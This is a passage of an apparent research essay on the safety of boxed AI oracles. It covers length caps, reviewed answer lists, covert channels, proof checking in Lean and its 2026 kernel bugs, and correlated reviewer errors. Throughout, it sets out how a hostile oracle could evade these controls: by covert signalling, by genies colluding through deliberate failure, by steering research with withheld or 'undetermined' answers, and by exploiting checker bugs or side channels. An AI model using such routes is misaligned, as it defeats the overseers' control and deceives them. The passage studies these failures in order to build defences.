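People can draw up L by judging each entry individually, or by estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting everything shorter. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K for an oracle that needs to give general answers.

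A reviewed list is a capability-insensitive safeguard if all the judgements are right. Reviewers make mistakes, however, and the chance of at least one grows with the list. Suppose each entry has probability q of being dangerous despite having passed review, independently of the others. A list of N entries then contains at least one dangerous answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a thousand, this is 0.2% for a list of two, about 3% for a list of 32, and 64% for a list of 1,024. A weak AI might never notice the bad entry, while a hostile and highly capable one would choose it every time. The failure rate can therefore rise with capability, but only to a limit set by the reviewers. A developer can plan for that limit without knowing how capable the AI is.

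The drawback is the labour, because each additional bit doubles the number of answers to review. At a minute per answer, reviewing every possible answer takes about 17 hours for ten bits and about two years of nonstop work for twenty. The review also has to be repeated for each new question, because "yes" may be a harmless reply to one question and disastrous to another.

With a length cap, nobody reviews every message the oracle could send. Ten characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, allow about 200 trillion messages, so the case for safety rests on the belief that no message this short could do serious harm. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the AI knows about its readers and the world. A short message can have a large effect when something is already in place to respond to it. For example, a 50-bit password can open an account that controls a fortune. A more capable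 AI might find more of these opportunities, or a shorter way to persuade a particular operator.

To put this in the notation of the previous section, let K(C) be the length of the shortest dangerous message that an AI of capability C can find. If a more capable AI can find anything that a less capable one can, K(C) never rises with C. A cap of n bits fails when K(C) is n or less, so the output limit's failure probability is

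p₁(C) = P(K(C) ≤ n)

which can only stay the same or rise as the AI improves. Suppose a weak AI needs 400 bits to do harm and a strong one needs 40. A cap of 100 bits would have a perfect record against the first and fail against the second.

Testing gives little warning of this, because it can put an upper bound on K but not a lower one. If testers find a dangerous message of 300 bits, they know that K is at most 300. If they then search for a shorter one and find nothing, a better searcher might still find one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that developers who are unsure about the longest safe message may have to choose a much smaller L than they would like. With a limit of about ten bits, people can review every possible message and no longer need an estimate of K.

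### Few bits and great harm

Security researchers have been trying to limit hidden communication since 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a program that must not pass it to the program's owner. But the owner receives a copy of the bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount charged. For a channel that nobody can remove, Lampson advised reducing its capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows.

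That advice assumes a smaller leak does less damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this fails when the sender can choose what to leak. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one fragment of a customer's record rather than another, but a strategic AI that can leak only one bit can use it to reveal whether the customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

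According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only under at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact to communicate.
- The capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information gained by learning it.

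The last condition is easy to meet when harm requires a long document, but very hard when a single fact is enough to cause it. A fact that is as likely to be true as false has an entropy of one bit. A diagnosis that applies to one person in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, so the limit would have to keep the oracle almost silent.

Schroeder de Witt is concerned with an AI that passes secrets to an accomplice, whereas an oracle's operators are not normally its accomplices and have asked for the information. They also share a code with the AI from the start, since they wrote the question and both sides know what "yes" means. This helps the AI communicate, but it also lets the operators choose what the bit is about. Even a very capable AI can do little harm by telling them which of two colours to paint a corridor, but one bit could matter enormously if they ask which of two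 designs to use for the next AI.

The criticism therefore weakens the case for the length cap much more than the case for the reviewed list. The case for a cap infers from a small number of bits that the harm will be small, and Schroeder de Witt disputes that inference. Reviewers of a list assess what would happen if people acted on each answer. If they judge correctly, one answer can't do more harm than the worst entry on the list, whatever the AI's strategy.

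Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to get worse as AIs become more capable. Planning and an understanding of other minds help the sender decide where to use its bits. A more capable monitor would mostly be better at finding and narrowing hidden channels, which doesn't help much if a narrow channel is enough. The argument is theoretical, although it draws on experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games.

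A limit on the rate of communication may also fail to stop short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity by the standard definition, but it can still deliver a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

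Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits a system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise from systems that are in danger only if they leak continuously at a high rate. A boxed oracle is the first kind if one short message can free it. If the shortest dangerous message is 40 bits long, an oracle that may send one bit a day could send it in 40 days.

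### How safe answers combine

An oracle that gives m answers of n bits each can produce 2ᵐⁿ different sequences of answers. Reviewers who have approved each of the 2ⁿ possible answers still have not approved any of the sequences, because answers that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, developers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that are safe on their own, but the two together can produce any of 1,024 ten-bit messages, one of which may be dangerous.

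The arrangement is safe if somebody can check the first half of the answer on its own, because the developers can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If nobody can judge the first half without the second, each oracle can supply half of the dangerous message, expecting the other to do the same, since the complete message would free them both. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for such oracles break down into parts that people can verify one at a time.

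A single oracle that answers several questions raises the same problem, since it could spread the dangerous message across its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require its reward to be episodic, meaning that the AI cares only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many questions later. Such an AI has no reason to give up reward now to prepare an escape.

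This requirement concerns what the AI wants, which an output limit does not control. Developers can easily stop counting rewards after each question, but it is much harder to know that training has produced an AI that cares only about the rewards that were counted. For a single answer, a correctly reviewed list therefore protects people whatever the AI's goals are, but over a long series of answers the design depends on the AI having the right goals.

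Christiano's genie story shows how hard it is to avoid that dependence. Suppose the owner wants a long solution to a problem, and a program can check whether a solution works. The owner asks one genie whether it can find a solution one digit long, asks a fresh genie about two digits, and continues until one succeeds. The owner then settles the digits in order by asking more genies whether there is a solution of that length that begins with 0, with 1, with 10, and so on. The procedure takes about two questions for each bit of the solution. The filter reports "yes" only if the genie has shown it a working solution, and the owner destroys any genie that fails.

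If every genie does its best, the owner gets the shortest solution the genies can find, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. No genie chooses this solution, so none can pick one that contains a harmful message. The genies can't falsely claim success, but they can pretend to fail. By doing so for short solutions and reporting success at the right moments, they could steer the search to any valid solution they know of, including a longer one that contains the harmful message.

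Any genie that held back would be destroyed, and the genies could not talk to one another. Commenters replied that similar genies might still coordinate by predicting what the others would do, and that even genies with different goals might cooperate for a share of the benefits. Christiano answered that a genie would not sacrifice itself if it cared more about its immediate reward than about anything that happened later, which is much the same requirement as Armstrong and O'Rourke's. Christiano eventually wrote in a note on the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

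### The danger of a yes-or-no oracle

People on AI forums have argued that even an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" would be dangerous. In one version, the oracle answers honestly until people trust it completely, while working out a procedure that would achieve its own goals. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which the oracle can convey by answering questions such as "Is the first bit 1?" It can eventually transmit the whole procedure this way and lead people to carry it out.

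Limiting the length of each answer does little to restrict how much an oracle can say in total if people can ask as many questions as they like. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, so an oracle answering one yes-or-no question per second could transmit it in about three months.

The weak step in the argument is from transmitting the procedure to getting people to carry it out. Critics asked why anybody would put such questions to an oracle millions of times. Answers to questions about the weather might happen to spell out a program, but the program does nothing unless somebody decodes and runs it. One reply was that a malicious user would deliberately ask for a program bit by bit. An impatient user might do the same after finding no other way to get a long answer. In either case the danger comes from the questions as well as the answers, and a cap on the total number of questions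 would prevent it.

An oracle could also do harm without dictating anything, because people choose their next question based on the last answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can lead an investigation down any of about a million paths, and the reviewers who approved "yes" and "no" as answers to the first question won't have considered where every path leads.

Adding "undetermined" as a cautious third option raises the number of paths to about 3.5 billion. The oracle could steer research even by repeatedly answering "undetermined". Suppose a laboratory asks about ten possible ways to control advanced AI, and the oracle answers "undetermined" for the nine that would work. The laboratory may well fund the tenth. Nobody could easily show that the oracle had lied, because it claimed only that it didn't know.

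### Uncounted bits and rising caps

The counting argument holds only if it counts every bit the AI can send. In the dialogue about the provability oracle, the choice of when to reply added ten bits to a three-bit answer. Christiano's filter prevents this by accepting messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reporting at the end of it. But an AI might find other ways to send extra information, such as making the operator's screen flicker, and a more capable AI would probably find more of them.

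A side channel that reaches the operator can weaken the answer branch of the fault tree as well as bypass it. If the operator sees "yes" along with a signal that nobody counted toward the output limit, they have received a longer message than the reviewers approved. The limit then fails because isolation has failed, even though every answer came from the approved list.

Operators may also choose to raise the cap. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent that acts through text, with less "action-bandwidth" than other agents. It also predicts economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight of AI. A correct answer chosen from a list of 32 may still frustrate a doctor or engineer who needs to know the reasons for it. As an AI becomes more capable, a tight limit withholds more useful information from people.

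If operators give in to that pressure, they may change the kind of limit they use as well as its size. Each extra bit doubles the work of review, so people can't extend a reviewed list very far. Operators who want sentences instead of single words will probably have to replace the list with a cap on length and rely on an estimate of K. The AI's greater capability would then have led them to give up a limit that holds against any AI for one that weakens as capability grows.

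## Answers checked by formal proof

If operators find a one-word answer too short, an alternative to raising the cap is to let the AI write at any length and send the text to a machine instead of a person. For a mathematical question, the text is a proof and the machine is a proof checker.

### From statement to verdict

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proof, and returns "accept" or "reject". The statement is written in a language with exact rules, so it has only one meaning. The proof spells out every step from the axioms (the system's starting assumptions) to the statement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but that it has so many steps that a computer is needed in practice.

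Arithmetic gives a small example. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Two rules define addition:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses the second rule to turn 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1), and again to turn 2 + 1 into S(2 + 0). The first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2. So 2 + 2 is S(S(2)), the number two places after 2, which is 4. Without understanding addition, a checker can compare each line with the rule it cites and reject the proof if any line doesn't match.

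The Riemann proof is written in Lean. Lean's large front end turns the code that people and AIs write into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the front end makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. People can also export the explicit proof and check it with other kernels. Alpöge and Claude took months to find the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a kernel called con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

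### Why a better prover doesn't help

A checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the statement really follows from the axioms. Write V(s, π) = 1 if the checker accepts π as a proof of the statement s, and V(s, π) = 0 if it rejects it. Soundness means that if s does not follow from the axioms, then

V(s, π) = 0 for every π

This covers every proof anyone could write, including those too long or strange for a person to follow. A more capable AI can search possible proofs faster, but it cannot find a valid proof of a false statement because none exists. Any attempt to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 from the two rules above must break a rule. A sound checker is therefore a capability-insensitive safeguard against false statements, and its failure probability p₂(C) is zero however large C is.

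This assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another. An AI that found a contradiction could use it to prove any statement, true or false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a standard set theory, ZFC, is consistent together with an axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice, and these cardinals are infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. A contradiction there would shock mathematicians and have consequences well beyond oracles.

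### Bugs in the checker

A real checker is a program, and it is sound only if the hardware, software and specifications its guarantee depends on, called its trusted base, are correct. In July 2026, two bugs showed that Lean's kernel was unsound.

The first bug, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) attributes to Patrick Hulin working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs already prevented this. The second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and both Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

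In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that when the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of definition, it checked a simplified version that could omit parts of the original. Lean's front end would have caught the error, but an attacker could bypass it by sending the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura also reports that nanoda did check the omitted part but had an unrelated bug. The proof was designed to exploit that bug too, by putting something in the omitted part that nanoda would wrongly accept. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the attack worked even when the proof was checked with the recommended tool.

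Developers had fixed nanoda's bug about a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like the kernel's. If Breitner is right, capability was a common cause of the two discoveries, even though the bugs were unrelated. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

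*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, then a short burst of them in 2026, once AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but a safety case for a hostile oracle would have to assume that the oracle would.

A simple formula describes the risk. Let b be the probability that the checker has an exploitable bug, and h(C) the probability that an AI of capability C finds and uses it if it exists. Then the checker accepts a false statement with probability

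p₂(C) = b × h(C)

This can be almost zero for a weak AI and rises towards b for a very strong one. Years of correct verdicts on honest proofs mostly show that h was small, because honest authors rarely do the odd things that trigger such bugs.

Unlike an operator's weakness for flattery, though, a bug can be fixed permanently, and AI also helps the people trying to fix bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the kernel, and its developers fixed them all. Nanoda, the second checker, caught every one. Two days before the postmortem, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Selsam's results show that a second checker can detect such errors, but the Collatz episode shows that one AI-assisted attack can get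 past both the kernel and the second checker. Paulson recommends putting less in the kernel, so that there is less to get wrong.

Lean's developers have also started to prove that their checkers are sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

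Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and also helped find the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so an AI that wanted to hide a flaw there would have needed to exploit a bug in that kernel too. Nothing suggests that Claude tried. But developers who thought their boxed oracle might be hostile would not want a copy of it to build their checker, because the checker and the oracle would then depend on the same model.

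### Statements that don't mean what people intended

Adding more sound checkers doesn't help if people give them the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean includes 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

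That mistake is fairly harmless for an oracle, because the false statement has no proof for the checker to accept. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. For example, someone might type "smaller than 0" instead of "greater than 0" as the condition on a, b and c. No natural number is smaller than 0, so the statement covers no cases and is trivially true. The AI can prove it in a line, and people may believe they have a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

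Such a slip is easy to spot in one line of code but much harder in thousands. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI had proved it. That is reasonable evidence if the AI is cooperative, but a hostile AI would also be able to prove a statement that was wrong in its favour.

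The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its statement takes one line and uses definitions that experts had already reviewed. Loeffler and Stoll published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same one. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof matched the official version byte for byte, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function.

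The chance m that people got the statement wrong does not depend on the AI's capability, but a more capable AI is better at noticing and using such a mistake. As with a reviewed list of answers, the failure rate therefore rises with capability only up to a limit, which here is m. Extra checkers do not lower this limit. Suppose that each checker has an exploitable bug with probability 0.1, independently of the others, that m is 0.02, and that the AI finds and exploits every flaw. An answer that should be rejected then gets past one checker with probability 0.118, two with probability 0.030, and three with probability 0.021, which is just above the limit of 0.02.

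A more capable AI may also raise m, because people ask harder questions of an AI that can answer them, and harder questions tend to need longer statements. If people then have an AI write the statement, they lose the protection of having fixed the question themselves.

### True results that do harm

Even if the checker is sound and the statement means exactly what people intended, the result can still be dangerous. For example, if the theorem is that some forged message will get past a bank's software, a thief who sees the checker output a 1 would learn that such a message is worth looking for.

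People choose the theorem that the provability oracle tries to prove, so they bear most of the responsibility for this kind of harm. But capability matters here too, because a strong AI would prove many dangerous theorems that a weak one would not.

A more capable AI has more ways to steer people by withholding proofs, even though it still can't make the checker accept a falsehood. If people ask about ten theorems and the AI can prove only three of them, it can choose which of those three to prove, and so produce any of eight patterns of results. If it can prove all ten, it can produce any of 1,024. An output limit that caps the number of questions restricts this kind of steering, but a better checker does not.

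### From theorems to anything easy to check

A proposal on an AI forum extends Alice's design from theorems to all problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a schedule that meets every constraint is a certificate that such a schedule exists. In this "NP-oracle", the AI gives its certificate to a checker, which outputs one bit and discards the certificate.

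People often want the schedule itself. If many schedules would work and the AI picks one, it could use that choice to send a message. The proposal removes the choice by using yes-or-no questions to extract one particular solution, as Christiano's genie scheme tried to do.

For example, a user can find the smallest factor of 91 above 1 by asking the AI yes-or-no questions and checking its proofs. The user first asks whether 91 has a factor between 2 and 9, and the AI proves "yes" with the certificate 7. The user then asks about the range from 2 to 5, and the AI proves "no" by showing that 91 is 7 × 13 and that both are prime. A second "no", for the range from 2 to 6, leaves 7 as the smallest factor, a result the AI had no influence over. The same method works for a 600-digit number with about 1,000 questions, provided that the AI can factor it.

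Christiano's genies could steer the search by pretending to fail. Here a "no" also needs a proof, so an AI that withholds one can only stop the search. However, for most problems there is no known short proof of a "no". Showing that no earlier schedule works might require checking every one.

The proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the AI unpredictable questions. For example, a colour-blind checker might have two balls that look identical to it but that the AI says are different colours. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. The AI can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise even an AI of unlimited ability can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Computer scientists have proved that a more elaborate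 version of this method works for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including perfect play in many games.

This protection also doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, but it relies on isolation in a way that a written proof does not. The AI must not learn how the coin landed. If it learns this through a side channel, it can convince the checker that two identical balls differ. Verification would then fail because isolation had failed, and a more capable AI would be more likely to find the side channel.

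The proposal acknowledges that refusal to answer might be a fatal problem. It suggests that people fix their sequence of questions in advance or replace an AI they suspect of withholding answers. It is also unclear how much extra computing the AI would need to carry out its side of an interactive proof.

### Proof-carrying output

A 2026 design applies proof checking to everyday decisions. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose "proof-carrying output", in which an AI returns an answer together with a proof that it obeys some published rule. A named authority, such as a tax agency, publishes the rule as a function φ (phi). For inputs x and an answer y, the answer complies if and only if

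φ(x, y) = 1

An independent checker tests the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The user then commits the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the checker's version to a ledger that nobody can alter. The proof stays hidden unless an auditor asks for it. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking that a self-driving car obeys its rules, and making recommendations transparent.

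Unlike Alice, they let the answer out. If M answers satisfy the rule, the AI can choose among M messages, which lets it send log₂(M) bits. If a tax bill has only one correct total, the AI has no choice. A rule for a car might allow a million routes, and a strategic AI can use the resulting 20 or so bits however it likes without breaking the rule. A short list of allowed answers would limit this, as it does for any other oracle.

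The ledger helps people work out afterwards who relied on what, but it doesn't stop a hostile answer that complies with the rule. The design also excludes ordinary prose. Other methods are needed to check whether the rule is correct and whether the inputs are genuine, since a flawless tax calculation can still start from a forged receipt.

### Discarding the proof or reading it

Burning the checker leaves people with a verdict but no proof to study. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes belief in a Lean-checked theorem as essentially an appeal to authority. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts such results but does not claim to know they are true before studying them.

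An AI has far more freedom in writing a valid proof than in stating a theorem. The exported Riemann proof takes up about 61.6 billion bytes, and an AI could vary almost any part of it, including the names of the lemmas, the order of the steps and the detours, without making it invalid. Written versions of the argument run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The checker guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that the proof is safe to read. If people read such a text, the output limit no longer protects them, and they depend on operator resistance instead.

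A proof in Lean is also code, so it can affect the computer that checks it. The Xena blog describes how Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The author ran the code in a sandbox, since in theory it could delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Borrowing the machine was sensible among colleagues, but in a test of a hostile oracle, the checkers should not borrow their machine from the people who run the oracle.

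People could compromise between destroying a proof and reading all of it. They could use another program to shorten the proof and rewrite it in a standard form, which would remove many hidden messages, although the AI would still have chosen the main ideas. Or they could keep the proof sealed and use only the theorem, which is enough when the result matters more than the reasons for it.

### How proof checking fared in 2026

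Before AI, formal proofs were slow work. Hales notes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had produced in 11 days. The same month, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in that proof.

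Much AI mathematics is still not formally checked. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. None of the three had any Lean code. They make up less than 1% of the papers without Lean code, but that figure includes only errors that somebody noticed.

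Lean code attached to a paper does not always mean that a machine has checked the paper's result. According to the Xena blog, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not even state the main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the remaining tests on the other theorems, though the blog's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

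Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, working with GPT-5.6, found a bug in how Lean splits strings of text and used it to make Lean display a very short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The kernel was not at fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) lists version 4.33.1, which people used to compile the Riemann proof, among those affected. Successful compilation was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, which made the separate checks on the exported proof very important.

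No checker rejected the Riemann proof, but some checks ran into problems. The versions of con-leche and con-ron (the Rust translation) that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof and returned no verdict. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Five of the 175,187 modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

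Proofs are still growing. De Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running independent checkers will not scale to that size. If AIs write proofs faster than people can run several checkers on them, people may settle for one checker. Greater capability would then weaken verification even if the AI found no bugs in the checkers.

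### Is the provability oracle useless?

Bob conceded that Alice's final design might be safe, but considered it useless. He thought proving more theorems would add only a little to the world's general progress and would not protect anyone from other, less careful AIs. AI safety researchers also rarely know in advance exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking of the right one.

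Alice's example is now a fair test. The equivalence that Mamino proves gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ZFC with the extra axiom about large infinities. That system is stronger than ZF, so Lean's verdict does not settle whether ZF proves the hypothesis. But nearly everyone was more interested in whether the hypothesis is true, and Alice's machine could have answered that by outputting a single 1.

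That would have had some value, because mathematicians could have dropped the "if" from the many published theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds". But the reaction to the real proof supports much of what Bob said. In remarks reprinted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Sutherland called it a historic moment and looked forward to the work of understanding the details, which a bare 1 would not have provided.

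Bob's objection is weaker when the theorem is about software. People who ask whether a checker can ever accept a false proof mostly want to know that it can't, and few need to read why. They could write the program and its specification themselves, give both to a boxed oracle, and learn from one bit whether the program is safe to use. Some of those programs could be parts of the box. This is a real use for Alice's machine, and con-leche suggests that AI is already good enough for it, though in that case Claude wrote the program as well as the proof. It still falls well short of protecting the world from other AIs, which Bob was asking for.

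Nobody who did this mathematics in 2026 worked under Alice's rules. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts and read a great deal of what it wrote. OpenAI's October release came closer to following them, since people chose the problems and the model solved most of them from a single prompt. But OpenAI published 722 papers. If it had kept only the checkers' verdicts and destroyed everything else, it would have had only about 250 verdicts of 1 to publish.

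## Answers checked by people or by other AI models

A proof checker can't test the answers to most questions people would want to ask an oracle, such as whether a medicine will work, whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether an economic plan contains a trap. A person or another AI model has to judge these answers, and how well either works as a safeguard depends on how capable the oracle is.

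Adding a second reviewer makes up for an unreliable first one only to the extent that the second catches what the first misses. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how much people's mistakes overlap, and more recently they have done the same for AI models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). They studied N-version programming, the voting scheme that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, so the experiment tested people's mistakes in writing software rather than in reviewing answers.

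Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

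Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs.

If the failures were independent, about 127 such coincidences would be expected in a million inputs. This estimate comes from multiplying the individual failure rates of each pair of programs, adding up the products for all 351 pairs, and subtracting a little for inputs counted more than once. The actual number was about ten times as high, a gap of 100.51 standard deviations. A gap of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

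The gap is much wider for larger groups. By the same arithmetic, if the programs failed independently, three or more would fail together less than once in the million tests. This happened 704 times, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs that decide by majority, which is lower by a factor of about 18. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600.

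### The faults that programs shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

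Another shared mistake did much less damage. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so the programs got some borderline cases wrong. Each program failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times.

Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. In some cases the same inputs happened to trigger faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the program. Two reviewers with different training, or even different weaknesses, may therefore still miss the same wrong answers, and somebody has to test both on the same set of answers to find out whether they do.

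Distance and experience did not prevent these overlaps. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's programs. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might simply be harder than others, an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee's model makes precise.

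### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They complained that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with no common development method, that 200 tests were far too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In their own later study, with six programs in six languages, identical faults were rare.

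Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested their own work before the 200 tests, which only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. Their specification also gave the programs more room to differ, because it was six pages long and left the choice of method to the programmer, while the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms. The UCLA study had also counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, so it had not tested independence.

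The best support for Knight and Leveson's reply comes from a repeat of the experiment by a group led by NASA, which used a development method close to the one the critics preferred. The group tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. This does not prove that people's mistakes always overlap, because all these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson stressed that their result was conditional on a single application.

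Mark Joseph, one of the former UCLA students, made a criticism that is more relevant to an oracle than to a missile system. He argued that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if the programs make the same error at the same time. If they fail in different ways, people can see that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it gives no result when it needs to. That is true of an aircraft, which must keep flying, but an oracle's operators can usually discard an answer and lose only its usefulness, so disagreement among reviewers can protect them.

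### AI models that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer can share weaknesses with the oracle as well as with other reviewers. If the reviewer and the oracle have learned the same misconception, the reviewer will approve honest mistakes that the oracle makes because of it.

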